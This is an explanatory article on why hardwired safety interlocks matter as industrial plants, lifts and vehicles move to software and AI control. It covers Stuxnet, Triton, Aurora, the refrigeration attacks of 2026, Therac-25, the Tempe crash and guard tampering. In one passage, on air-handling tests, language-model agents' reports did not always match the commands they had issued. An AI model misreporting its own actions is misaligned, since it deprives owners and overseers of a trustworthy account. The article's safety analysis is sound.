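Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, interfered with uranium-enriching centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the control-security specialist Ralph Langner, reconstructs what it did. The centrifuges were fragile, and the plant had a protection system, controlled by a program, to keep production going when some of them failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it from the others. This could raise the gas pressure in the rest, so other valves released gas when the pressure climbed too high.

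The plant kept its control network off the internet, and separate controllers handled the protective valves and the rotor speed. But engineers and contractors programmed controllers with ordinary laptops and the manufacturer's software, and these carried the worm into the control network.

According to Langner, an early version of Stuxnet temporarily displaced the protection program, and the pressure rose while the operators' screens showed normal readings. A later version targeted the controllers that set rotor speed and at one stage raised that speed by about a third. The plant did not shut itself down in either case because the intruders controlled the equipment that should have reported trouble.

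Langner writes that the pressure attack's results are unknown. For the later period, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Centrifuges there often broke down for ordinary reasons, so the replacements cannot be attributed to Stuxnet with certainty. A rotor-speed limiter that the controllers could not override, like a lift's mechanical governor, would have opposed the speed commands whatever the screens showed.

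### Triton and the trip that exposed it

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant had a dedicated safety instrumented system (SIS) that used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, in which three processors vote. This nominally provided the separation specified in the process-industry standard.

The security company FireEye, which investigated the attack, reported in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (December 2017) that the intruders had gained remote access to the engineering workstation for the safety controllers. The controllers' key switch had been left in the programming position, so no one had to be at the cabinet to reprogram them.

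The intruders then tried to change the software the controllers ran. In August some controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and entered their safe state, which shut down the process. The owner investigated and found the malicious code. Julian Gutmanis, one of the investigators, later told a security conference that the examination of an earlier shutdown, in June, had not identified an attack.

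The self-checks that exposed Triton are meant to catch random faults, and they caught the intrusion because the intruders had made a mistake. They would not have detected a change that was consistent across all three processors. The pressure relief valves would still have worked, but the shutdown system, which is meant to act before them, might not have responded in a real emergency.

FireEye noted that the intruders already had access to the plant's control system. They could probably have stopped production from there, but they went on to the safety system, so FireEye concluded that they wanted to be able to cause physical damage. Nobody has published evidence of exactly what they planned to do.

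Schneider Electric reported in January 2018 that the code had exploited an unknown flaw in an older version of the controller's firmware. US government analysts, who called the code HatMan, found that once installed it could have given the intruders continued access regardless of the key's position. A key switch that software reads is therefore weaker than one that physically disconnects the means of writing to the controller.

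The US Department of Justice, in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022), accused an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute of taking part in the hacking. The charges describe two emergency shutdowns and a later, failed attempt to enter the systems of a US company that ran similar plants. No court has tested these allegations.

### Recent flaws and the problem of updates

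Published flaws in safety controllers are not rare, and they have continued to appear since 2017. In February 2025 CISA issued notices covering safety controllers from Rockwell Automation and a Schneider Electric range that includes a safety model. According to both notices, someone on the network could make the controller stop responding.

If the controller for a de-energise-to-trip function stops, the machine should be left in its safe state, and the harm is lost production or passengers stuck in a lift. A function that needs power to act would fail instead. The notices show that flaws exist, but not how often anyone exploits them.

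Molema warns in *A Balancing Act* that an attacker could deliberately trigger a lift's fail-safe response, stopping the lift to hold a building to ransom. He recommends that a lift under attack should disconnect from the outside world and keep running on its own. This is possible only if no safety function needs the connection.

Fixing a flaw takes longer in safety equipment than in an office computer. Each change needs an impact analysis, verification and often endurance tests, which Molema says could take months. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch to learn about the flaw. He proposes keeping the communications software separate, so that engineers can update it without reassessing the safety program.

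Security measures can also interfere with safety. Molema describes a manufacturer whose security staff wanted two-factor login for all work on a connected lift controller. The company refused because maintenance staff must be able to log in and carry out safety functions even when the second factor is unavailable.

### Cybersecurity rules for lifts

ISO 8102-20, *Electrical requirements for lifts, escalators and moving walks* (2022), is the first standard written specifically for lift cybersecurity. It applies to new equipment that can connect to building networks, cloud services or service tools, even if it connects only while a technician is on site. It covers the product from development to scrapping and takes most of its requirements from IEC 62443, the main security standard for industrial controls.

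Schröder's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity* (2024) describes how a lift's functions are divided into four domains. Schröder's Maintworld article *Do Lifts Need to Be Protected Against Cyber-Attacks?* gives examples of what interference could do in three of them.

| Domain | Examples | Possible result of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Electronic governors and safety gear | Protection no longer acts |
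| Essential | Controller, drive, door control | Car stops at the wrong height, so people trip |
| Alarm | Emergency call system | Trapped passengers cannot reach help |
| Other | Advertising displays | No security level applies |

Security levels describe how capable an attacker the equipment should withstand. In IEC 62443, level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, level 2 deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 sophisticated attacks by people with specialist skills, and level 4 the same with extensive resources. Liftinstituut reports that ISO 8102-20 requires level 3 for safety functions and level 1 for alarms. If the US charges are right, the group behind Triton would probably belong at level 4, which is higher than the lift standard requires for any function.

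Schröder stresses that a high SIL indicates reliability and a high security level indicates protection against skilled attackers, with no direct correlation between them. An electronic governor needs to be assessed for both.

ISO's *Electrical requirements for lifts, escalators and moving walks* (2026) is a draft revision that national standards bodies could vote on from April to June 2026. It renames the safety domain "SIL-rated" and adds detailed rules for software updates, including protection of people during the update, a compatibility check, validation afterwards, recovery if validation fails, and a record of what happened. Annexes relate the draft to the EU's Machinery Regulation and Cyber Resilience Act. Publication of the European version is planned for November 2027.

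The draft counts configuration parameters as software and treats changing one as new software development unless the manufacturer has already evaluated the effect. *Lifts in the New Millennium* foresees remote updates in which machine learning helps to choose new settings. Under the draft, each setting would have to lie within a range that someone had already assessed. A separate specification, part 21 of ISO's *Electrical requirements for lifts, escalators and moving walks* (2026), has covered on-site and remote updates since February 2026.

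Neither edition of ISO 8102-20 applies to lifts installed before its publication, and Liftinstituut notes that certification is voluntary. Germany's workplace rules go further. Since March 2023, the technical rule TRBS 1115-1 has required operators to include cyber threats in the hazard assessment for safety-related control devices, and authorised inspection agencies must check that operators have carried out the measures. Maintworld says Germany has about 800,000 monitored lifts, and that in most of them the emergency call system and the controller may be the only parts open to digital attack. A locked cabinet or a password can then be enough to protect them.

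According to TÜV NORD's *Protecting lifts from IT attacks* (2023), its inspectors expected to ask whether the operator had assessed the cyber risk, what measures followed, which software version the controller ran, and whether security updates were available. These questions concern records more than the program itself. Inspectors often have only a version number on a sticker on the control unit, according to *When Software Takes Control*, and no reliable way to tell whether someone has since loaded different software.

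TÜV SÜD's remedy is a code on the lift that opens its digital records, including the approved version and every service visit. These records would reveal an undocumented update only if the inspector also read the program signature from the device and compared it with the approved one. An intruder who had altered the firmware might be able to falsify that reading too, so the inspector still needs to trigger the governor and watch the chain open.

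## Harm that occurs while the interlock works

An inspector who trips a lift's governor and sees the safety chain open knows that the lift has protection against overspeed, but not whether it has protection against dangers that do not involve speed. Designers use a hazard study to choose what each interlock measures. A team goes through the machine or plant part by part and asks, for example, what would happen if the flow in a pipe were too high, too low or reversed, usually considering one deviation at a time.

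A working interlock can still allow or cause harm in three ways. First, a series of commands can do damage while every measured quantity stays within its limits. Second, the designers may have missed a hazard, or identified it but not installed a device to guard against it. Third, some processes have no safe state, so an interlock that stops them causes harm.

### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007 Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, tested whether commands alone could break a large machine. It used a diesel generator rated at 3.8 megavolt-amperes, enough to supply a few thousand homes.

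In the United States, the voltages of a generator and the grid both rise and fall 60 times a second, and the two should be connected only when their voltages rise and fall together. Otherwise the grid pulls the rotor into step almost instantly, putting the force on the shaft and its coupling to the engine. In the test, the circuit breaker between them opened and then closed while the two were out of step, several times. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reports that high mechanical stress ultimately damaged the generator. A video CNN broadcast that September shows the machine jolting and small pieces of the coupling flying off, according to SEL, which makes protective relays for power systems.

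Published explanations differ on why the protection did not prevent the damage. GE Digital Energy, which also sells relays, says the generator ran without a synchronism check, the function that stops a breaker from closing out of step. The test assumed that attackers had already defeated this check. A paper from SEL instead emphasises that protective relays tolerate small, brief deviations to avoid disconnecting a healthy generator, and that the attack does its damage within this tolerance.

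GE attributes the damage in the Aurora test to a missing interlock. SEL, which thought CNN had sensationalised the risk, says the protection was present and working but the damage was done before the relays had reason to act. The test therefore provides little evidence about a generator whose synchronism check is wired separately from the controls and still works. An overspeed trip would not have helped either way, because a rotor can be out of step while turning at almost exactly its rated speed.

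A lift that reverses repeatedly resembles SEL's version of Aurora. Each journey is permissible, and only the sequence does damage.

### Liquid in the compressors

In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to a food plant in Israel because its cold rooms and freezers were warming up. They expected a mechanical failure but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and locked them out by changing the password on the central one, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. Profero, the security company that handled the response, attributes the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state.

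The plant had two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. On the older one, the intruders changed only settings, including the protection limits, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, they also erased the controller's configuration and left motorised valves open. Liquid carbon dioxide then reached the compressors and destroyed three of them. Compressors are built to squeeze gas, but liquid hardly compresses, so it strikes the moving parts like a solid object. The rebuild took most of a week, partly because the new compressors did not match the old ones, as Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports.

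The intruders could not reprogram the plant's relief valves, which opened and vented the gas. The valves protected the pipes and vessels from bursting, but a relief valve cannot detect liquid at a compressor's inlet. The other protection limits were settings in the controller, so the intruders could rewrite them. Neither account mentions a switch that would have cut the compressors' power on detecting liquid. Such a switch might have saved the compressors if it had acted in time.

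Help Net Security argues that sending a command to a controller has long been easy, but learning which valve positions will wreck a compressor takes years in the trade. It says this lack of process knowledge has kept attacks that damage equipment rare, and that AI models may now supply the knowledge. An AI controller searching for energy savings could also reach a harmful combination of valve positions by accident, without anyone knowing it was harmful, if nothing rules that combination out.

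### Freezers at 50 °C

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, intruders took remote control of refrigeration equipment in several hundred French supermarkets. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026) reports that early findings pointed to forced defrosting. Freezers normally defrost briefly to melt ice off the cooling coils. Some temperature settings reached 50 °C.

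Counts of the affected stores differ. Clubic's *Ça ne demande pas de technicité supplémentaire* gives at least 300 in the group that owns Intermarché, where cabinets heated for six hours, and about 200 in other chains. Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack on supermarket fridges across 6 European countries, freezers reach 50°C* cites a French police figure of up to 700 in total. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation, which also covers reports of fires.

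According to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, the cold room in one store reached 50 °C and set off the sprinklers, which flooded the stockroom. The sprinklers responded to the heat as designed, but a defrost command rather than a fire had caused it.

None of these reports states whether the freezers had a hardwired cut-out. If a room reached 50 °C, no device that measured its air temperature had switched off the heat before then. The heater could still have had its own cut-out to prevent burnout or fire, which would trip at a temperature far above the one that spoils food. The reported fires might mean that some stores lacked this device too. Investigators have not published a cause.

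Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the affected controllers, already knew of the danger. In October 2025, a year before the French attack, it published a technical bulletin describing attacks in 2022 on 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 shops in Israel, according to Diario TI's *Un ataque informático rompe la cadena de frío en supermercados de Francia* (2026). Danfoss said that most of the systems involved in France were old products, and it had advised customers to consider replacing them.

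On 2 November a second wave hit more than 40 stores in seven countries, starting at about 2 a.m., according to ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*. Managers of Delhaize stores in Belgium received a text message warning of rising temperatures at about 4 a.m., and staff at a shop in Stockholm did not notice until 5.30.

Alarms worked better at the French national blood service, where attackers tried to change temperature and defrost settings at three sites and staff responded in time, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers*. Unlike an alarm, a cut-out would remove the heat even when no one could respond.

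Alarms also fail when they depend on the equipment they monitor. An engineer at the security company HarfangLab told Clubic that the attackers in France could have disabled the temperature alarms, and recommended independent probes. The trade magazine Food & Drink Business notes that one widely used range of controllers coordinates the compressors and keeps the temperature records that food-safety rules require.

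### One sensor for control and protection

A controller's measurements can mislead every system that relies on them even if nobody has attacked it. Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, had AI agents monitor a simulated timber kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong readings, none of the AI models in the 2026 test identified the fault, according to the Swedish electronics news site etn.se. The wrong readings led to damaged wood in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

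In an invented example, a wood-drying kiln should hold its air at 60 per cent relative humidity, and an alarm sounds if the reading falls below 50. The sensor starts to read too high, and the error grows by half a percentage point an hour. Whenever the reading rises above 60, the controller dries the air to bring the reading back down. After 24 hours the reading is still 60 per cent, but the true humidity is 48. The wood dries too fast and cracks, and the alarm stays silent because it uses the same sensor.

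When a sensor drifts, the controller adjusts the process to keep the reading at its setpoint, so the reading looks normal while the true value is wrong. Without a controller, the drift would produce an odd reading that someone might question. The more closely the controller follows its sensor, the better it hides the drift. The same applies to a learned model if the drifting sensor is its only source for that quantity.

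A second humidity sensor, used only for protection, would reveal the drift. An alarm set to sound when the two readings differed by five points would do so after ten hours, when the true humidity was still 55 per cent. Two sensors cannot show which of them is wrong, so a kiln that has to keep running would need three, as on a turbine. Sensors of the same type in the same hot, damp air may also drift together. A thermometer with a wet sleeve, which measures humidity by how much evaporation cools it, is less likely to fail in the same way as an electronic sensor.

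Software can sometimes detect a drifting sensor without a duplicate sensor to compare it with, because the drift changes other measurements. In the example, the vents would be open wider than usual for the same reading. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) proposes a language-model agent that compares a machine's performance with its normal baseline and looks for causes of any difference, such as sensor drift. The paper says such agents are constantly vigilant and reason with less bias than humans. The agent still needs data that the drift affects, because the controller holds the sensor's own reading steady.

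Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, similarly says that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. Agents also need to know what the readings mean, since 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but a serious fault in a cooling system. RISE is working on descriptions that give software each sensor's location, what it measures and which values are plausible. The published account doesn't give the number of models or runs, so the test shows that current agents can miss a drifting sensor, but not how often they do.

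### Limits on what an AI agent may command

Engineers can put a checking program between an AI agent and the equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes language-model agents that adjusted the settings of a real air-handling plant through such a program. Over 14 runs, the program refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setting that the agent had no permission to change in that run, nine would have exceeded a limit on the total change, and one was too large a step. The agents brought the temperature or humidity they were controlling into its target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

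The limit on total change is the most useful of the three here because it stops a series of commands that would each pass on their own. But a simple limit can also block a good decision. Eleven of the refusals concerned the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's guidance advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. The agents' reports did not always match what they had done, so an owner should rely on the layer's log to find out what happened.

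*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) compared a strict rule layer with a weaker one in simulated industrial tasks. With a language model giving the commands, the strict layer blocked all 64 attempts that its rules define as unsafe, while the weaker one let through 16 of 28. The agent completed about as many tasks with the strict layer (54 of 72) as with the weaker one (52). The paper points out that this perfect score is measured against its own rules. The test would count a dangerous command as safe if no rule covered the danger, just as a relief valve does not respond to liquid in a compressor.

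### When stopping does the harm

In January 2024 intruders sent false commands to the heating controllers of a district energy company in Ukraine. More than 600 apartment buildings lost their heating for about two days in sub-zero weather, according to the security training organisation SANS. A boiler's interlocks guard against too much heat or pressure, not against cold flats, and their usual action, shutting the boiler down, would also have left the residents without heating.

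Some AI control designs rely on being able to stop the plant safely. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), AI agents propose a response to a fault and test it in a simulation of the plant. If they find no safe plan in time, they hand control to the safety system. This suits a chemical reactor that can shut down safely, but a heating network or a hospital's ventilation would need another fallback, such as a standby controller with fixed settings.

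A lift is normally safe when it stops, but a fire can make stopping dangerous. If water from the firefighting reaches a door contact and breaks its circuit, the safety chain opens and the car stops between floors. The passengers are protected from falling and crushing but not from smoke. Many lifts therefore have a fire mode, in which a signal from the fire alarm sends the cars to a chosen floor to wait with their doors open.

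The safety chain plays no part in choosing which floor a lift goes to during a fire. A faulty AI dispatcher that ignored the fire signal could send a car to the burning floor and open the doors there, while every safety switch operated as it would on a normal journey. Wiring the signal to each car's own controller, and giving it priority over the dispatcher, prevents a dispatcher fault from causing this, but a fault in the car's controller still could.

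Smoke fans pull smoke out of a building or keep it out of the stairs. An ordinary fan stops when its motor overheats, to protect the motor, but stopping a smoke fan during a fire would let smoke fill the escape route. Many variable-speed drives offer a fire mode that disables most of the drive's automatic shutdowns and keeps the fan running until it fails. If faulty software switched this mode on during normal running, the motor would lose its protection, so the fire alarm system should control the mode instead of the building controller.

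In many road tunnels, fans push smoke along the tunnel, away from the people stuck behind the fire. If the fans stop, smoke can spread back over those people, and if the fans reverse, it reaches them sooner, even though every fan is running within its limits. The right direction depends on where the fire and the people are, which a switch on the fan cannot detect.

Emergency stops that work correctly can still do harm if they happen often. In a normal lift stop, the drive slows the car and the brake only holds it. In an emergency stop, the brake has to absorb the energy of everything that is moving. In a lift with a rated load of 1,000 kg and the proportions used earlier, the full car and counterweight together weigh 3,500 kg and carry about 11 kilojoules at 2.5 m/s. If the car is descending and stops at 0.4 g, the excess weight on the car's side adds about 4 kilojoules. Such a stop therefore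 turns about 15 kilojoules into heat at the brake, compared with almost none in a normal stop.

A controller whose erratic commands opened the safety chain several times a day would wear the brake linings much faster than the designer expected.

### A new limit for each new danger

Engineers usually respond to a newly discovered danger by adding a device that measures it. After Aurora, Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs the Idaho laboratory, patented a *Method for protecting an electric generator* that disconnects a generator whose signal is out of phase with a reference. In November 2026, five US agencies advised owners of refrigeration equipment to set limits in the devices downstream of the controller and to add alerts for deviations, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026).

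Patrick Lamplmair of the security company Tributech told ITPro that equipment should check every temperature setting against physical limits before acting on it. That check would stop an order to heat a freezer to 50 °C, but it might not stop a forced defrost, because defrosting is a normal function and need not involve an abnormal setting. A thermostat that directly cuts the heater's power would work regardless of which command had switched the heater on.

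The table lists a device that could answer each danger, and a related danger that the device would miss.

| Danger | Possible hardwired device | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Generator connected out of step | Relay in the breaker's closing circuit that compares the two voltages | Jolts from faults elsewhere on the grid |
| Liquid entering a compressor | Switch that detects liquid at the inlet and cuts the motor | Loss of lubricating oil |
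| Freezer heating its contents | Thermostat in the heater's supply | Food thawing because the cooling is off |
| Drying too fast in a kiln | Separate humidity switch that stops the drying | A fault that affects both humidity sensors |
| Lift reversing repeatedly | Relay that counts reversals and stops the car at a landing | A car that never visits one floor |

Each device protects only against dangers that someone has thought of. A team can study single deviations, but there are soon too many combinations to study. A plant with 50 adjustable settings has 1,225 pairs of settings and 19,600 groups of three. An AI controller that changes many settings together can reach combinations that human operators never tried, so years of safe operation under human control are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

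Some dangers have no single threshold. Warm air is normal during a short defrost but harmful after an hour, so a freezer needs a timer as well as a thermostat. The right direction for a tunnel fan depends on conditions that change during a fire. The more conditions a limit depends on, the more likely designers are to put it in a program, which again exposes it to software faults and intruders.

Fitting devices to existing equipment is slow. Sabcobel, which looks after refrigeration for Delhaize stores, told the Belga news agency that it had been working to protect its customers since the French attack, but that the units needed physical modifications. The second wave came three weeks after the first.

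Added safety devices also stop equipment that is working properly. If each device trips falsely once in 20 years on average, a plant with ten of them has a false trip every two years, and a plant with 40 has two a year. Designers can reduce the harm by making each device shut off only the part that creates the danger. For example, a thermostat that cuts off only a freezer's heater does little harm when it trips falsely, because the compressor keeps running, whereas one that shut down the whole freezer would let the food thaw.

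## Interlocks that people remove or bypass

Each false trip also gives a machine's operators a reason to remove the interlock that caused it. Designers sometimes leave an interlock out because they expect software to do its job. Good wiring doesn't help in either case, because the interlock isn't in the circuit.

### A radiotherapy machine without its predecessor's interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. It produced X-rays by firing an electron beam at a target, and this beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. For electron treatment, a turntable moved magnets into place to spread the beam. For X-rays, it moved in the target and a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient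 received a massive overdose.

The earlier Therac-20 also had a computer, but its makers had added it to a machine that could work without one. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the Therac-20 kept mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored electron beam scanning. For the Therac-25, on sale from late 1982, AECL gave much of this work to software and decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

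AECL installed eleven machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. Three died of complications related to the overdoses, including one who already had terminal cancer, and the other three suffered radiation injuries.

Two of the deaths followed treatment at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator there typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment.

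The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose far below the one prescribed, because the radiation had saturated its sensors. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. Three weeks later the same sequence of typing caused an overdose that killed a second patient.

After these accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, checked the Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. The machine had been blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers since it arrived, sometimes three times a week when a new class started and then not for months. Borger traced this to the students' unusual editing, which triggered the same software fault as in Tyler. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam off.

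The hardware had therefore both contained the fault and hidden it. Staff saw blown fuses, but nobody connected them with a software fault that could kill. AECL's quality assurance manager did not know that the two machines shared some routines. Likewise, a hardwired interlock may be the reason an AI controller has run for years without an accident, so that record alone cannot justify removing the interlock. The number of times the interlock has acted would be better evidence.

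The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a certain counter was zero, which happened regularly because the counter could hold only 256 values. If the operator pressed a key at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming with a light.

Correcting the Tyler fault would not have removed this one. The final repair plan, in 1987, added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. Leveson and Turner advise designers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them.

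### Pressing the key to proceed

The operators' screens did not show the overdoses, and the operators had learned to ignore the machine's stops. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a "treatment pause", an operator could restart the beam with one key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. The Tyler operator testified that most malfunctions did not involve patient safety. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

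In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the Therac-25 shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the proceed key four times, with the same result. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. The autopsy found that, had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

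Suppose a clinic has 40 pauses a day on 250 days a year, and one of those 10,000 pauses is dangerous. An operator who investigated them all would find nothing wrong with 9,999. Continuing becomes the sensible response to almost every pause, and the operator cannot recognise the dangerous one.

Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL in November 1985 to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that operators could no longer restart it with a single key. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three. It accepted the full change only after the Tyler deaths, under pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration.

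AECL's assurances also discouraged hospitals from suspecting the machine. The company blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It then claimed that the repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns that December, staff ruled out the machine partly because of that claim.

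### Emergency braking switched off in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, which relied partly on machine learning. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

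The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two reasons for the switch-off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which braking command to follow if both systems sent one.

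Volvo's braking was itself a computer system, with a radar, a camera and a program, rather than a hardwired interlock. Without it, the car lost a second, separately developed program that could have braked when the first one failed to. A simple switch could not have replaced it, because a switch cannot recognise a pedestrian.

Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classed her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous movements each time the class changed. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its limit of 0.71 g. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in that situation, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second it would brake hard only if it could still prevent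 the collision. The car struck her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

Braking at 0.71 g as soon as the system recognised the emergency, without that second's delay, would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. This is a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, and it ignores the time the brakes take to reach full force.

Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, which covered the board's preliminary findings, reported that Uber's reason for disabling emergency braking was to avoid erratic behaviour. That reason fits the one-second delay in Uber's own system better than the decision to switch off Volvo's system, which the final report attributes to the radars and the brake module.

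Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the real car was travelling at 43 to 44 miles per hour in the last seconds before impact, about the top speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed to work. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, independently replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

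The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision. Besides the technical safeguard, Uber had removed a human one in late 2017, when it cut the crew from two people to one.

Before the crash, Uber had switched off one of the two systems because they conflicted. Afterward it resolved the conflict by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, so that both systems could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay. Uber said this did not increase false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

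### How often workers defeat guards

Engineers at Uber and AECL decided which protection to leave out, but in factories the people who run and repair the machines often make that decision themselves. The main figures on this come from Germany, where accident insurers have studied the problem for two decades.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) questioned about 1,000 safety experts and examined some 200 machines in detail for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. They found that workers defeated about 37 per cent of protective devices, temporarily or permanently, on both old and recent machines, according to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012). DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a newer online survey.

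| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 1,000 safety experts | 839 people, mostly safety specialists |
| Industries | Metalworking | All, with metal, wood, chemicals and electrical best represented |
| Share defeated | About 37% of protective devices | 27.2% of machines |
| Of which permanently | Not separated here | 10% of machines |

The 37 per cent is a share of devices and the 27 per cent is a share of machines, so the drop does not show that the problem has shrunk. In the newer survey, 57 per cent of respondents thought that tampering had declined over ten years and 19 per cent thought it had grown. DGUV recruited the respondents through trade fairs, magazines and social media. The 27.2 per cent figure is the average of their estimates, which they based on experience and which varied widely.

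Workers most often defeat guards that open, such as doors with interlock switches. Some 45 per cent of respondents said this happens often or constantly, compared with 15 per cent for light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less.

When asked which tasks lead to the most tampering, 63 per cent of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52 per cent setting up the machine and 51 per cent repairs. In all three, someone needs to watch the machine move, but opening the guard door stops it. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* gives poor safety design as the most common reason for tampering, and DGUV found in the earlier project that some maintenance was impossible without a bypass.

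About half the respondents knew of a case in which a supervisor was aware of the tampering. A quarter reported an accident caused by tampering, and another 27 per cent reported a near miss. *GERMANY* (2022), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal, to tampering. The survey did not ask respondents to count injuries, so that total must come from other data.

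### Bridging a lift's door contacts

Lift technicians have a legitimate reason to bypass door contacts. If a contact fails, the safety chain stays open and the car cannot move, but technicians may need to move the car to reach the fault. The European standard EN 81-20 introduced a controlled way to bypass the contacts in 2014, and ISO 8100-1 adopted it.

The lift must have a marked bypass switch or plug in its control cabinet or test panel. Using it disables normal operation, including the automatic doors. A technician can then move the car only with the inspection or emergency controls, at no more than 0.63 m/s, while a light flashes beneath the car and an alarm sounds. The device can bypass the contacts on the landing doors or the car door, but not both at once. When the car door's contact is bypassed, a separate signal must confirm that the door is closed before the car can move.

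A piece of wire across the contacts has none of these limits. If a technician leaves it there and puts the lift back into service, the safety chain stays closed even when the doors are open. If only the landing contacts are bridged, the car can run while a landing door is open onto an empty shaft. If the car door's contact is bridged too, the car can leave while someone is stepping through the doorway. Protection against unintended movement may not respond either, if it uses the same contacts to detect an open door.

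In December 2011, a lift in an office building on Madison Avenue in New York rose with its doors open as a woman was stepping in, and killed her. City investigators concluded that mechanics had bypassed the door safety circuit while working on the lift and returned it to service without restoring the circuit.

The newer rules add a check that can catch a forgotten bypass wire. When the car stands at a landing with its doors open, the door contacts should also be open. If one still reads as closed, the lift must not return to normal operation. Software can run this check, so it may reveal that someone has bypassed a hardwired interlock. Lifts built to older rules may not have this check.

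### How AI control could lead to more bypassing

The link between AI control and interlock bypassing in lifts and factories is an inference from these cases, none of which shows an AI controller causing staff to remove an interlock. Therac-25 operators learned to override a machine that stopped too often, and the German surveys found that tampering is most common during fault-finding. In the Tempe case, engineers switched off a working safeguard because it conflicted with a learned system.

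Needless trips are the most direct way for a software fault to lead people to bypass an interlock. Suppose an AI controller plans a new path for a robot on every cycle and runs it close to the speed at which the safety system cuts the power. If the robot exceeds that speed six times in an eight-hour shift and each restart takes five minutes, the factory loses half an hour of production. The controller is at fault, but the workers see the safety system stop the robot, and they can recover the lost time by raising the safety system's speed limit or bridging its output.

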